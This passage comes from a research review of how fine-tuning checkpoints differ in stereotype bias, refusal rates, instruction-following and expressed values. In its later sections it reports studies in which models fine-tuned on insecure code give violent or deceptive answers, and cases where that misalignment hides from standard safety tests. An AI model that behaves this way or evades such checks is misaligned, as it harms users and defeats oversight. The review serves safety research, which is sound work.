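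The one-epoch models finished only about 24% of their answers, compared with nearly 89% after 32 epochs, so learning to finish could hide a loss of variety. The models also came from separate runs on different amounts of data, so they don't show how behaviour changes between checkpoints of one run. More repetition didn't always help, as the smaller Qwen3-4B did best at 8 epochs, with 29.1%, and had fallen to 12.4% by 128 epochs.

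Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest contrary evidence from checkpoints of the same run in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths problems with long, verified solutions. Scores on coding and science fell early in training, then recovered and passed the original model's. By epoch 8, accuracy had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond. The results were fairly stable across seeds. Keeping an early checkpoint from this run to protect the model's general abilities would have meant choosing a worse model.

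Ren and colleagues found that some out-of-distribution scores fell late in training when they ran 16 epochs with a learning rate that never decreased. When they also doubled the learning rate, more of these scores fell and maths accuracy dropped too, so an ordinary accuracy check would have caught the damage in that run.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that Jin and colleagues and Ren and colleagues may disagree because they tested different tasks. The training data and base model probably matter too. When Ren and colleagues replaced the long solutions with short human-written ones of mixed quality, there was little or no recovery, and the final score on the coding test was 20.4%. Training on short but clean solutions to the same problems gave 40.3%, so length alone was not the cause. Smaller models also recovered less, and the smallest,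 with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse even after long training.

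## Stereotypes and other biases from one checkpoint to the next

No published study seems to have used a bias benchmark to compare the checkpoints that different criteria would select from one fine-tuning run. The evidence on bias is therefore less direct than the evidence on maths. The closest work follows one model through the later stages of its training, and the rest compares seeds, older text classifiers or pretraining checkpoints.

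### Bias scores during post-training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* measured stereotypes in the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,677 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype, for example about old people, and the other makes a contrasting statement. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotype the higher probability, after adjusting for length. A score of 50% means no overall preference.

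OLMo 2's developers fine-tuned the model on example responses, then trained it on preferences between responses, and finally used reinforcement learning, saving a checkpoint every 200 steps. Over the 26 reinforcement-learning checkpoints, the bias score stayed between 59.3% and 59.9%, a range of 10 pairs. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a science test, varied more, from 38.9% to 41.0%. Choosing among these checkpoints by any criterion would have given almost the same overall bias score.

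These checkpoints had very similar weights, though, so their behaviour was unlikely to differ much. The researchers compared the weights of four checkpoints from the last stage and found a typical cosine similarity of at least 0.999998, where 1 means the weights point in exactly the same direction. Ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning at a high learning rate would probably change the weights much more.

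The study includes only one checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning. Its scores differ from those of the last checkpoint before post-training by more than the total suggests:

| Category | Pairs | Before post-training | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 508 | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Gender | 320 | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| Nationality | 216 | 53.2% | 56.5% |
| Sexual orientation | 93 | 48.4% | 40.9% |
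| All ten categories | 1,677 | 59.8% | 59.1% |

Rises in some categories cancel much of the fall in others. Even the change for race, a net 17 pairs, would be statistically significant only if the model's preference switched on no more than about 75 of the 508 pairs. The table leaves out the categories that changed least, so it makes the changes look larger than they were across the whole test.

The study offers an explanation for this stability. Models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly if its words often appeared near each other in the pretraining text, and this correlation emerged within the first few thousand steps. The researchers then tested whether post-training had replaced the internal basis of these preferences. They disrupted the preference by adding noise to the words naming a group, then restored the model's internal state at one word and layer. A state copied from the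 model before post-training restored the preference about as well as the post-trained model's own state did.

The strength of a preference could still change. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. Post-training had no consistent effect on this bias, so a developer would have to measure it for each model.

### The same recipe with different seeds

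*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* reports the largest changes in bias between models of equal accuracy. It studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have described in people. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-7B with LoRA on Tulu-2, a collection of instructions and responses, using three seeds. They tested each model on 32 biases, 30 of them with 1,000 test cases each.

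Each case has a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias. To test anchoring, for instance, the neutral question asks what share of some equipment to allocate to a new procedure, and the other version first asks whether the share should exceed 74%. If the two answers are a₁ and a₂, the score for most biases is

score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂),

where k is 1 or −1, whichever makes a positive score indicate the expected human bias. Scores run from −1 to 1. The table gives the average scores for five biases, including the two that changed most between seeds (negativity and status-quo bias).

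| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group bias (favouring one's own group) | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Negativity bias (overweighting bad news) | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |
| Status-quo bias (preferring no change) | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| Framing effect (being swayed by wording) | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Stereotyping | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| MMLU accuracy | 45% | 46% | 45% |

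A developer looking only at MMLU would have no reason to prefer one of these models. Yet the second model favoured its own group much more than the other models did, and it was the only one with a strong reversed negativity bias. Sampling error can't explain these gaps. The 1,000 cases for each bias come from 200 scenarios, and even if scores varied between scenarios as much as the scale allows, the margin of error on a difference between two seeds would be under 0.3.

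The same thing happened with T5-11B, an older Google model, fine-tuned on the Flan instruction collection. Across three seeds, its in-group scores were −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67, while its MMLU accuracy was 51% each time.

These cases are among the most extreme. For half of the 32 biases measured in the OLMo models, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.08 or less. Stereotyping barely varied, so the results are much better evidence about judgement and decision-making than about social prejudice. On average, bias scores varied only slightly more between seeds than accuracy on the separate parts of MMLU did.

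The researchers concluded that pretraining is the main source of the biases. They had fine-tuned both OLMo and T5 on both instruction collections and checked which models had similar scores across all the biases. Grouping the models by pretrained model gave a silhouette score of 0.10, compared with 0.03 when grouping them by instruction data. A silhouette score near 1 means the groups are well separated and a score near 0 means they overlap, so even the better grouping was loose. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, which could account for some of the separation. However, the researchers found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models fine-tuned by other groups, which are more alike than OLMo and T5.

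This conclusion doesn't rule out large differences between checkpoints. All the checkpoints of a fine-tuning run share a pretrained model, so pretraining can explain the biases they have in common but not the differences between them. The differences between seeds are more relevant, though checkpoints from one run share more than runs with different seeds do, and may differ less.

### Earlier evidence from classifiers

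Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) had found something similar in text classifiers several years earlier. In *Your fairness may vary*, they fine-tuned more than a dozen models, including BERT and GPT-2, to recognise toxic comments. They trained each for one to three epochs and kept the version with the highest accuracy on development data, which is one of the usual selection criteria.

To measure fairness, they compared comments that mention a sensitive topic, such as religion, with comments that don't:

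unfairness = the larger of |TPR₁ − TPR₂| and |FPR₁ − FPR₂|.

TPR is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, FPR is the share of harmless comments that it flags, and the subscripts stand for the two groups of comments. This measure is called the equalized odds difference.

Bias can change from one checkpoint to the next while accuracy hardly changes. Suppose a test has 10,000 comments, of which 400 are harmless and mention religion. One checkpoint wrongly flags 20 of the 400, and another flags 60. If they perform identically on everything else, their accuracies differ by only 0.4 percentage points. But the second checkpoint wrongly flags 15% of harmless comments about religion instead of 5%, which could matter a great deal to people discussing their faith.

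Baldini and colleagues found that fairness could vary even more than accuracy between random seeds. Some of the extra variation is probably sampling error, because the fairness measure depends on smaller groups of comments and takes the larger of two differences. They also found that adding training data sometimes kept improving fairness after accuracy had levelled off, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might stop adding data too soon.

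*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* found that classifiers' fairness varied as much across the late epochs of one run as across separate runs. The evidence above doesn't show such changes within a run, and no one appears to have made the same comparison for cognitive biases in language models.

Baldini and colleagues also reduced unfairness without choosing another model. They adjusted a finished classifier's outputs, which reduced the equalized odds difference for religion by 50% in relative terms and lowered accuracy by 2%.

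### An earlier pretraining checkpoint with less gender bias

Studies of pretraining can follow bias over many more checkpoints. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, researchers at Apple tested the open model Pythia-6.9B on sentences from the WinoBias benchmark. Each sentence mentions two occupations and contains a pronoun that clearly refers to one of them. The model had to classify the person in a given occupation as male, female or of unspecified gender.

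The researchers estimated that stopping at about step 80,000 would cost 1.7% in accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and make the model 92.5% fairer. This percentage comes from a measure they call Jensen-Shannon divergence by parts. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p, the measure is

½ × [log(2/(1 + p)) + p × log(2p/(1 + p))].

It is zero when the model is certain of the correct answer, and it rises as p falls. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.002 at p = 0.9 and 0.31 at p = 0.1. The researchers averaged it separately over questions whose answer was "male" and questions whose answer was "female", and used the gap between the averages as their measure of unfairness. At the earlier checkpoint the gap was 0.05 instead of 0.73, a reduction of 92.5% before rounding. (The published formula can't produce a gap above 0.5, so the reported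 values are probably on a different scale. A constant factor would not affect the percentage.)

"92.5% fairer" therefore means that the model was almost equally good, or equally bad, at both kinds of question, not that it gave 92.5% fewer biased answers. A model that gave every correct answer a probability of 0.4 would have no gap. After step 80,000, Pythia got better at questions whose answer was "male", and the gap opened. The earlier checkpoint was therefore fairer at least partly because it had not yet learned to answer those questions well.

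Whether the change was visible also depended on the bias measure. An older measure, which counts how often the model picks the stereotypical answer, drifted slightly over training, with no unusual change around step 80,000. A developer monitoring that measure would have had no reason to keep the earlier checkpoint.

The results come from one pretraining run and cover one kind of bias. The researchers repeated the test with five seeds, but these changed only the order of the answer options, so the repeats don't show whether a second Pythia model would change at the same point. The fairer checkpoint's 1.7% loss on LAMBADA is also large enough that a developer could see it, and selecting by LAMBADA accuracy would favour the later checkpoint.

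Two checkpoints of a smaller Pythia model are more closely matched in ability. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* reports Pythia-1B scores that differ by less than one point between steps 109,000 and 130,000 on each of three general benchmarks. On the race category of CrowS-Pairs, the model gave the more stereotypical sentence a higher probability in 58.1% of pairs at the earlier step and 52.0% at the later one.

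That six-point gap is the largest between any two of the last twelve checkpoints tested, so singling it out exaggerates its importance. If any two checkpoints disagreed on a fifth of the 508 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a largest gap of about 4.6 points, or about 7 points if they disagreed on half. The published totals don't show how many preferences changed, so the gap is only weak evidence that the model's racial bias shifted.

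The same calculation weakens another result in the study. Across ten Pythia-410M models that differed only in their pretraining seed, scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19.4 points, while total scores ranged over only 3.9. The study presents this as a sign that totals can hide larger differences within categories. But the physical appearance category has only 72 pairs. If ten models had the same underlying bias and answered independently, their scores in this category would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, and the observed figure was 5.9. For the total, both figures were about 1.2 points. Models trained on the same text probably agree more than independent ones would, so some of the variation may be real, but the small number of pairs explains most of the wide range for physical appearance.

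### When the selection criterion is biased

In most of this evidence, any link between the selection criterion and bias would be accidental. A reward model could create a more direct link, because it scores the responses themselves and may score stereotyped ones higher. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's supervised checkpoint this way, so the method is realistic.

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 16 dedicated reward models on StereoSet, which pairs a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same context. Twelve significantly preferred the stereotypes about gender, and twelve preferred those about professions. None significantly preferred the anti-stereotypes in either category. On race, seven preferred the stereotypes and seven the anti-stereotypes.

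These preferences could be hard to notice in an average. The reward model Skywork-8B preferred the stereotype in about 64% of the gender pairs and 58% of the profession pairs, but only 43% of the race pairs and 40% of the religion pairs. Its rate over all the pairs was about 51%, which looks neutral.

Choosing a highly ranked reward model would not necessarily help either. Among 24 models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, tended to avoid stereotypes about race (a rank correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender, the correlation was −0.37, which is in the opposite direction but not statistically significant. The race and religion correlations came largely from differences between model families, so improving a particular model's RewardBench score might not reduce its bias.

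A biased selection criterion could favour the more stereotyped checkpoint. Suppose a validation set has 500 prompts, including 50 where the model could assume someone's gender. Checkpoint A follows the stereotype in 40 of these and checkpoint B in 25. If the reward model gives each stereotyped response an extra 0.5 points, this raises A's average score by 15 × 0.5/500 = 0.015 points relative to B's.

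That is a small advantage. If the difference between the checkpoints' scores on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.045. If the checkpoints were otherwise equal, the more stereotyped one would then score higher about 63% of the time instead of 50%. The reward model's bias would rarely outweigh a clear difference in quality, but it could regularly decide the choice between checkpoints of similar quality.

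Selection should pass on less of this bias than reinforcement learning does. Reinforcement learning repeatedly changes the weights to raise the reward, whereas selection can only choose among ten or thirty existing checkpoints. If they all stereotype equally often, selecting with a biased reward model cannot increase stereotyping. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not test either use, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

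Selecting checkpoints with a reward model that avoids stereotypes could cause a different problem, by favouring checkpoints that give evasive or off-topic answers. Of the five models the researchers studied in detail, only InternLM2-7B clearly preferred anti-stereotypical continuations overall. It also preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. But when the researchers added an instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B strongly preferred the relevant sentence, as the other four models did. The problem may depend on how a developer words the prompt.

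### Can bias scores be trusted?

If bias scores depend heavily on a test's format, including its wording, a difference between two checkpoints may reflect how they handle the format and have little to do with bias.

Multiple-choice tests are especially vulnerable because a model may favour particular answer letters. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* found that the one-billion and seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models did so strongly on BBQ, the stereotype benchmark whose scoring an earlier section explains, and that these preferences persisted after post-training. BBQ spreads the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and "unknown" answers about evenly over the three letters. If a model always answered A, about a third of its answers would therefore be of each kind. Half of its answers other than "unknown" would follow the stereotype, so its bias score would be zero even though it had ignored the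 questions.

If a later checkpoint's answers start to depend on the questions, its bias score could rise well above zero even though its stereotypes had not changed. The score could also fall if further fine-tuning makes the model favour one letter. A bias score near zero is therefore more convincing when the model also answers many of the questions correctly and uses all three letters.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on restaurant and business reviews that gave no clear sign of the reviewer's gender, then asked the models to guess it. After both LoRA and full fine-tuning, the models often favoured particular answer tokens strongly and unpredictably. This continued when the researchers reordered the options, switched to another base model or replaced the usual labels with emojis.

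The objection applies less to CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities of whole sentences and has no answer letters. This may be why the OLMo 2 models showed bias on CrowS-Pairs while their BBQ scores were close to zero. A fixed preference for one answer can't explain the large cognitive-bias scores, because a model that always chose the same option would answer the neutral and biased versions of a question identically and score zero. Such a preference could explain some of the scores near zero, though, so the seeds may differ partly in how much their answers depend on the question.

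The formula for cognitive bias divides by the larger answer, so a model that often answers near the bottom of the scale can get a large bias score from small changes. Changing an allocation from 50% to 60% gives a score of 0.17 in size, while changing it from 0% to 10% gives the maximum of 1. This effect may explain some of the large differences between seeds, and the average answers to each version of the question would show whether it does.

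Two tests of the same bias can also disagree. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the reward model ArmoRM-8B had almost no preference between male and female pronouns on WinoGender, but of the five models they studied in detail, it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet. Adding an explicit instruction to the WinoGender prompts changed between 9% and 32% of the models' individual choices. Using the same prompt for every checkpoint removes one source of variation, but a result that appears with only one wording is weak evidence of a general change in bias.

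Some researchers measure a model's internal states to avoid relying on answer formats. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed sentences, which lets them compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. They then check whether sentences about a social group have moved closer to positive statements, such as one calling a person trustworthy, or to negative ones. The shift correlated with changes in the models' measured bias or toxicity in 15 of 18 settings.

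The method takes about three minutes per checkpoint, compared with 44 to 156 minutes for DecodingTrust, one of the benchmarks the researchers used. For a run with 30 checkpoints, that is an hour and a half instead of 22 to 78 hours. They suggest using the method to decide when to stop training, but have not tested this.

Jeliński and colleagues' measure may also be too coarse for choosing between similar checkpoints. They produced most of the bias by fine-tuning on deliberately harmful responses. When they trained 21 separate models with different amounts of harmful data, their measure and the DecodingTrust score both jumped between 0% and 10% harmful data but didn't rise steadily after that. The measure could detect harmful training, but not how much harmful data was used or which groups the change affected. The researchers also had not ruled out that it partly reflects how readily a model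 refuses.

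## Refusals, instruction-following and values during fine-tuning

Several studies have measured refusals, instruction-following or expressed opinions at successive points of fine-tuning, so their evidence is more relevant to a developer choosing a checkpoint than the evidence on stereotypes. Only one of these studies compares checkpoints chosen by different criteria, and those checkpoints could come from different runs.

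### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Developers of chat models usually train them to refuse harmful requests before release. A company that then fine-tunes such a model on medical or legal questions can weaken its refusals, even if the new data contain nothing harmful. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, measure this safety drift as the fall in

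mean refusal rate = (RR₁ + RR₂ + … + RR₇)/7,

where each RR is the share of harmful requests the model refuses on one of seven benchmarks. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so they report wrongly refused harmless prompts separately.

One explanation for why fine-tuning can weaken refusals is that they depend on a few directions in the model's weight space, and updates for the new task overwrite those directions. Seth and colleagues note that this is contested, because other researchers found no clean separation between updates that affect safety and those that affect capability.

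Whatever the internal cause, a task score need not reveal the change. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, describe a small change in the weights, Δ, with two approximations:

change in task loss ≈ g·Δ

off-target drift ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ.

The vector g is the gradient of the task loss. The matrix F describes how strongly each direction of change alters the model's output on other prompts, such as harmful requests. Validation loss on task data estimates only the first quantity. Any part of Δ at right angles to g leaves the task loss roughly unchanged but can still add to the drift, which is the average KL divergence between the old and new outputs. The average probability of undesirable responses can rise by at most √(drift/2), so a drift of 0.02 would allow a rise of up to 10 percentage points.

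In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, to summarise news in English, Korean and Chinese. Its score on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference summaries, rose by 8.2 points. But the share of its Korean answers to harmful requests that an automatic safety classifier flagged rose by 4.5 percentage points [+1.9, +7.2]. A developer who looked only at ROUGE-L would have had no warning of this, but a broader test might have given one, since the model's score on general instructions fell.

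### Instruction-following and the number of epochs

O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned models in separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs on 5,000 examples from each of their four commercial tasks. They used the same two 8B models and training methods as in their one-epoch comparison, and added a smaller Qwen model. For each run, they measured validation loss, the judge's score on the task, and accuracy on IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

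Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs in every combination and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. The judged score did not follow validation loss, though the paper describes the score as holding or rising up to eight epochs in one place and as not improving in another. IFEval accuracy fell with more epochs in about half the combinations, and fell steeply on the tasks with many instructions. The fall from 0.73 to 0.34 mentioned earlier came from full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on the customer-support task. On information-extraction tasks, IFEval accuracy was already low and stayed flat.

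Selecting by validation loss would have picked a checkpoint from about two epochs and avoided most of the damage in the support runs. The judge's score gave little reason to prefer two epochs to eight, so a developer using it could easily have kept a model that followed other instructions badly. Validation loss worked better here only because its minimum came early. It doesn't measure instruction-following either, and in the InstructGPT work, where answers kept improving after loss began to rise, selecting by loss would have picked a worse model.

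O'Neill and colleagues say that most of the erosion comes from fine-tuning itself, and that extra epochs deepen it. The support runs don't fit this claim well. If the untuned model scored 0.78, the figure they give for the 8B size, it lost 5 points by epoch two and another 39 by epoch eight.

The pattern recurred with 10,000 and 15,000 training examples. Between one and four epochs, IFEval accuracy fell in 10 of 12 combinations, by an average of 15 points. These tests used only 50 prompts, so chance could account for most of a single fall of that size, but it is less likely to explain falls in 10 of the 12 combinations.

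The learning-rate schedule also mattered. In one extra run, O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the support task for eight epochs at a constant learning rate. Its validation loss was almost the same as with the usual schedule (0.13 and 0.14), but its IFEval accuracy was 0.15 instead of 0.39. The judge's task score was also lower, so the two models matched on loss but not on task score. This result suggests that an early checkpoint of a long run, saved before the learning rate has fallen, may follow instructions less well than a separate two-epoch run.

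### Harmful answers from epoch to epoch

Two studies from Canada's National Research Council tested safety after every epoch and found different patterns. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B for five epochs on two collections of general instructions, Dolly and Alpaca. They counted how often the models complied with the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. Compliance rose substantially in all four combinations of model and data, and either kept rising or stayed high with more epochs. The study reports no task scores, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary evaluation would have missed the change.

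In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) measured both task accuracy and safety. They trained four models for five epochs and tested each checkpoint on 1,840 unsafe prompts, using the classifier Llama Guard 3 to flag harmful answers. On the four datasets with checkable answers, accuracy rose throughout training for nearly all models. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common. By the end, the two 8B models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and only Llama-3.2-1B was worse on average.

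Task accuracy therefore rose while safety changed, although it rose less for the 8B models. Selecting by accuracy would usually have picked the last checkpoint, after safety had recovered. A criterion that favoured the first or second epoch, as validation loss often does, could have picked a less safe checkpoint. This is the reverse of what O'Neill and colleagues found for instruction-following. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovered, but a falling learning rate may have helped, if they used one.

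The two Canadian studies may disagree partly because one measured how often models complied with unsafe requests and the other measured how often their answers were harmful. A model can comply with an unsafe request and still write something harmless. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, harmful answers became less common between epochs 1 and 5 while compliance rose overall. A developer choosing the safest epoch could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the measure used.

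Their study also comes closest to comparing rival selection criteria. The comparison used SafeLoRA, which adjusts a LoRA update to preserve the weight changes associated with safety training. For Llama-3.1-8B on the yes-or-no reading test BoolQ, the most accurate checkpoint scored 90.69% and gave harmful answers to 10.02% of the unsafe prompts. The least harmful checkpoint scored 90.44% and gave harmful answers to 7.11%. The two checkpoints therefore differ by four correct answers out of 1,600 questions and about 54 harmful answers out of 1,840 prompts.

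This result is close to the claim this report examines, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose from 20 checkpoints across four LoRA settings, so the two checkpoints compared may come from different runs. Picking the lowest of 20 harm rates also exaggerates the gap. If all the checkpoints were equally safe and their errors were independent, the lowest rate would still be about 1.2 points below the average, while the observed gap is 2.9 points.

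The classifier, Llama Guard, may have contributed too. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions answered unsafe prompts with a single letter or word, and Llama Guard flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A Qwen model trained on the science test ARC appeared to give harmful answers to 48.7% of the prompts, but many of those answers were probably incoherent rather than harmful.

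Nikkumbh and colleagues checked a different guard against human readers. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, using three seeds. The share of Korean answers to harmful requests that the guard flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, with no detected change in English. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who did not know which answers came from the fine-tuned model, also found a rise, but it was only about 40% to 75% as large as the guard's. The study shows that an English-only safety check can miss most of a change, although scores did not match in this case because the model's score on its own task fell.

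### Repeated safety tests

Fraser and colleagues also tested the same models five times, sampling tokens with some randomness. Results generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning increases the number of requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. A developer comparing two fine-tuned checkpoints may therefore need several answers per prompt, even if one was enough for the original model.

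Compliance also varied with the seed. The widest range was for Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly, which complied with between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests across five seeds. If all five models had been equally compliant, randomness in their answers to the 440 prompts would typically have produced a range of at most about 4.6 points. The nine-point range is larger, but it is the widest of many that the researchers could have reported.

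### When emergent misalignment appears

Emergent misalignment is a broad change in behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow, flawed task. In the standard example, a model learns to write insecure code without telling the user, and then gives violent or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied when this change happens during a run. Their study is the closest within-run evidence on refusals, values or safety.

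In one study, researchers trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, using two seeds, and saved about eight checkpoints in each run of roughly 40 steps. Each checkpoint completed 240 sentences three times each, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The researchers also trained a matching model on secure code, and counted a checkpoint as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than its match. This comparison separates the effect of insecure code from the general effect of fine-tuning.

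Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed, which makes seven cases in all:

| Model and seed | Last step with no detected misalignment | Task skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 75.1% |
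| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 28 | 87.2% |

The task score was nearly flat over the later steps in some of these runs but not in others. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned the whole task by step 8, so the remaining 32 steps made it less aligned without improving its score. With the second seed, Qwen3-235B learned a quarter of the task after the last safe checkpoint, so a developer selecting by task score would have had a clear reason to continue. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared.

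That average is probably somewhat optimistic. A checkpoint with no significant difference may already be slightly misaligned, and Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the latest such checkpoint, which favours those that did well on the test by chance. The task is also unusual, since few developers want a model that writes insecure code.

Whether an earlier checkpoint could avoid unwanted behaviour while keeping most of the task skill depended on the training data and the behaviour. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after about 39% of their progress on the task, and no checkpoint avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task skill. With the code data, 13 combinations of model and seed became less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In 11 of them, an earlier checkpoint avoided this while keeping 99% of the task skill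 on average. Only five of the 15 affected cases showed both misalignment and a loss of truthfulness, so testing for one would often have missed the other.

Other work gives reasons not to rely on a fixed safe step. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and that no change in the model's internal representations reliably predicted its onset. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tested a method that restricts changes to certain internal features. The method robustly prevented misalignment over one epoch, but misalignment returned when training continued.

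A safety test can also miss misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight test questions. With a system prompt about coding, which resembled the insecure code data, it still gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of them. A developer who used the usual questions to select a checkpoint could therefore choose one that misbehaves mainly on prompts like those it was trained on.

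### Expressed values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions models expressed during fine-tuning. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and sampled five answers to each question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. The model's value on a topic is the average of these probabilities, and its drift between two checkpoints is the later average minus the earlier one.

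The researchers fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models for three epochs. When they trained the 3B Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, its probability of a neutral answer barely changed, but its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These changes match the training data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

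The study reports no loss of performance on four general benchmarks, including MMLU, but doesn't give the scores at each step, so it can't show whether a task score was flat during the first 9% of training, when most of this shift happened. If opinions settle that early, most of a run's checkpoints will express similar opinions, and the selection criterion will have little effect on them. Opposite changes on individual questions within a topic could still cancel out in the averages.

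Bhatia and colleagues then continued with preference training, which uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. They conclude that it changes values very little with popular datasets, because the two responses in a pair usually express similar views. Some of their results show larger changes. With SimPO, one of the three training methods, the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 0.27. When they built pairs that took opposite sides, another method, DPO, raised that probability for immigration by 0.53.

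### How much another checkpoint can help

Choosing another checkpoint helps only if the run contains one with better behaviour and an acceptable task score. If compliance with unsafe requests is high from the first epoch, as in Fraser and colleagues' runs, there may be no such checkpoint. Changing the training data or the learning rate might then help more.

Fraser and colleagues tested the effect of the data by replacing the answers in Dolly and Alpaca with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B, the model being fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on these answers led to far fewer harmful responses than fine-tuning on the originals, and with Dolly the model became safer after one epoch. The number of updates alone therefore can't explain the damage, much of which came from the content or style of the unfamiliar answers.

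Preference training improved the general abilities of Olmo, an open model developed by the institute Ai2, but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, for example when a user presented them as fiction. The AI company Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs in the Dolci dataset whose preferred response encouraged compliance and whose rejected response discouraged it. Ai2 described the work in September 2026. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) also identifies such pairs in Dolci and reports worse results on two safety benchmarks after preference training.

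This is consistent with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference training often changes values little, since in both cases the effect depends on how the preferred and rejected responses differ. Goodfire's method also predicts changes before a full training run, so a developer could remove or alter the examples instead of looking for a checkpoint that learned less from them. Ai2 says that Goodfire tested such edits to the data, but the account of Olmo does not compare them with keeping an earlier checkpoint.

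Other researchers look for risky examples among harmless data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning cumulatively moves a model's weights in a harmful direction, and scores each example by how far it moves them that way. Jung and colleagues choose examples that improve the target task while limiting the estimated drift on other prompts. In their experiments on coding, medical questions and other tasks, this reduced unwanted changes and kept task scores competitive.

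Choosing better data may not be enough either. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples and tested them with harmful requests. In one setting, avoiding the examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety training only lowered the success rate of these requests from 83.0% to 54.2%. Nikkumbh and colleagues had some success by adding five copies each of 47 of the original model's refusals to the training set. This reduced the rise in flagged Korean answers but made the model refuse more harmless requests.

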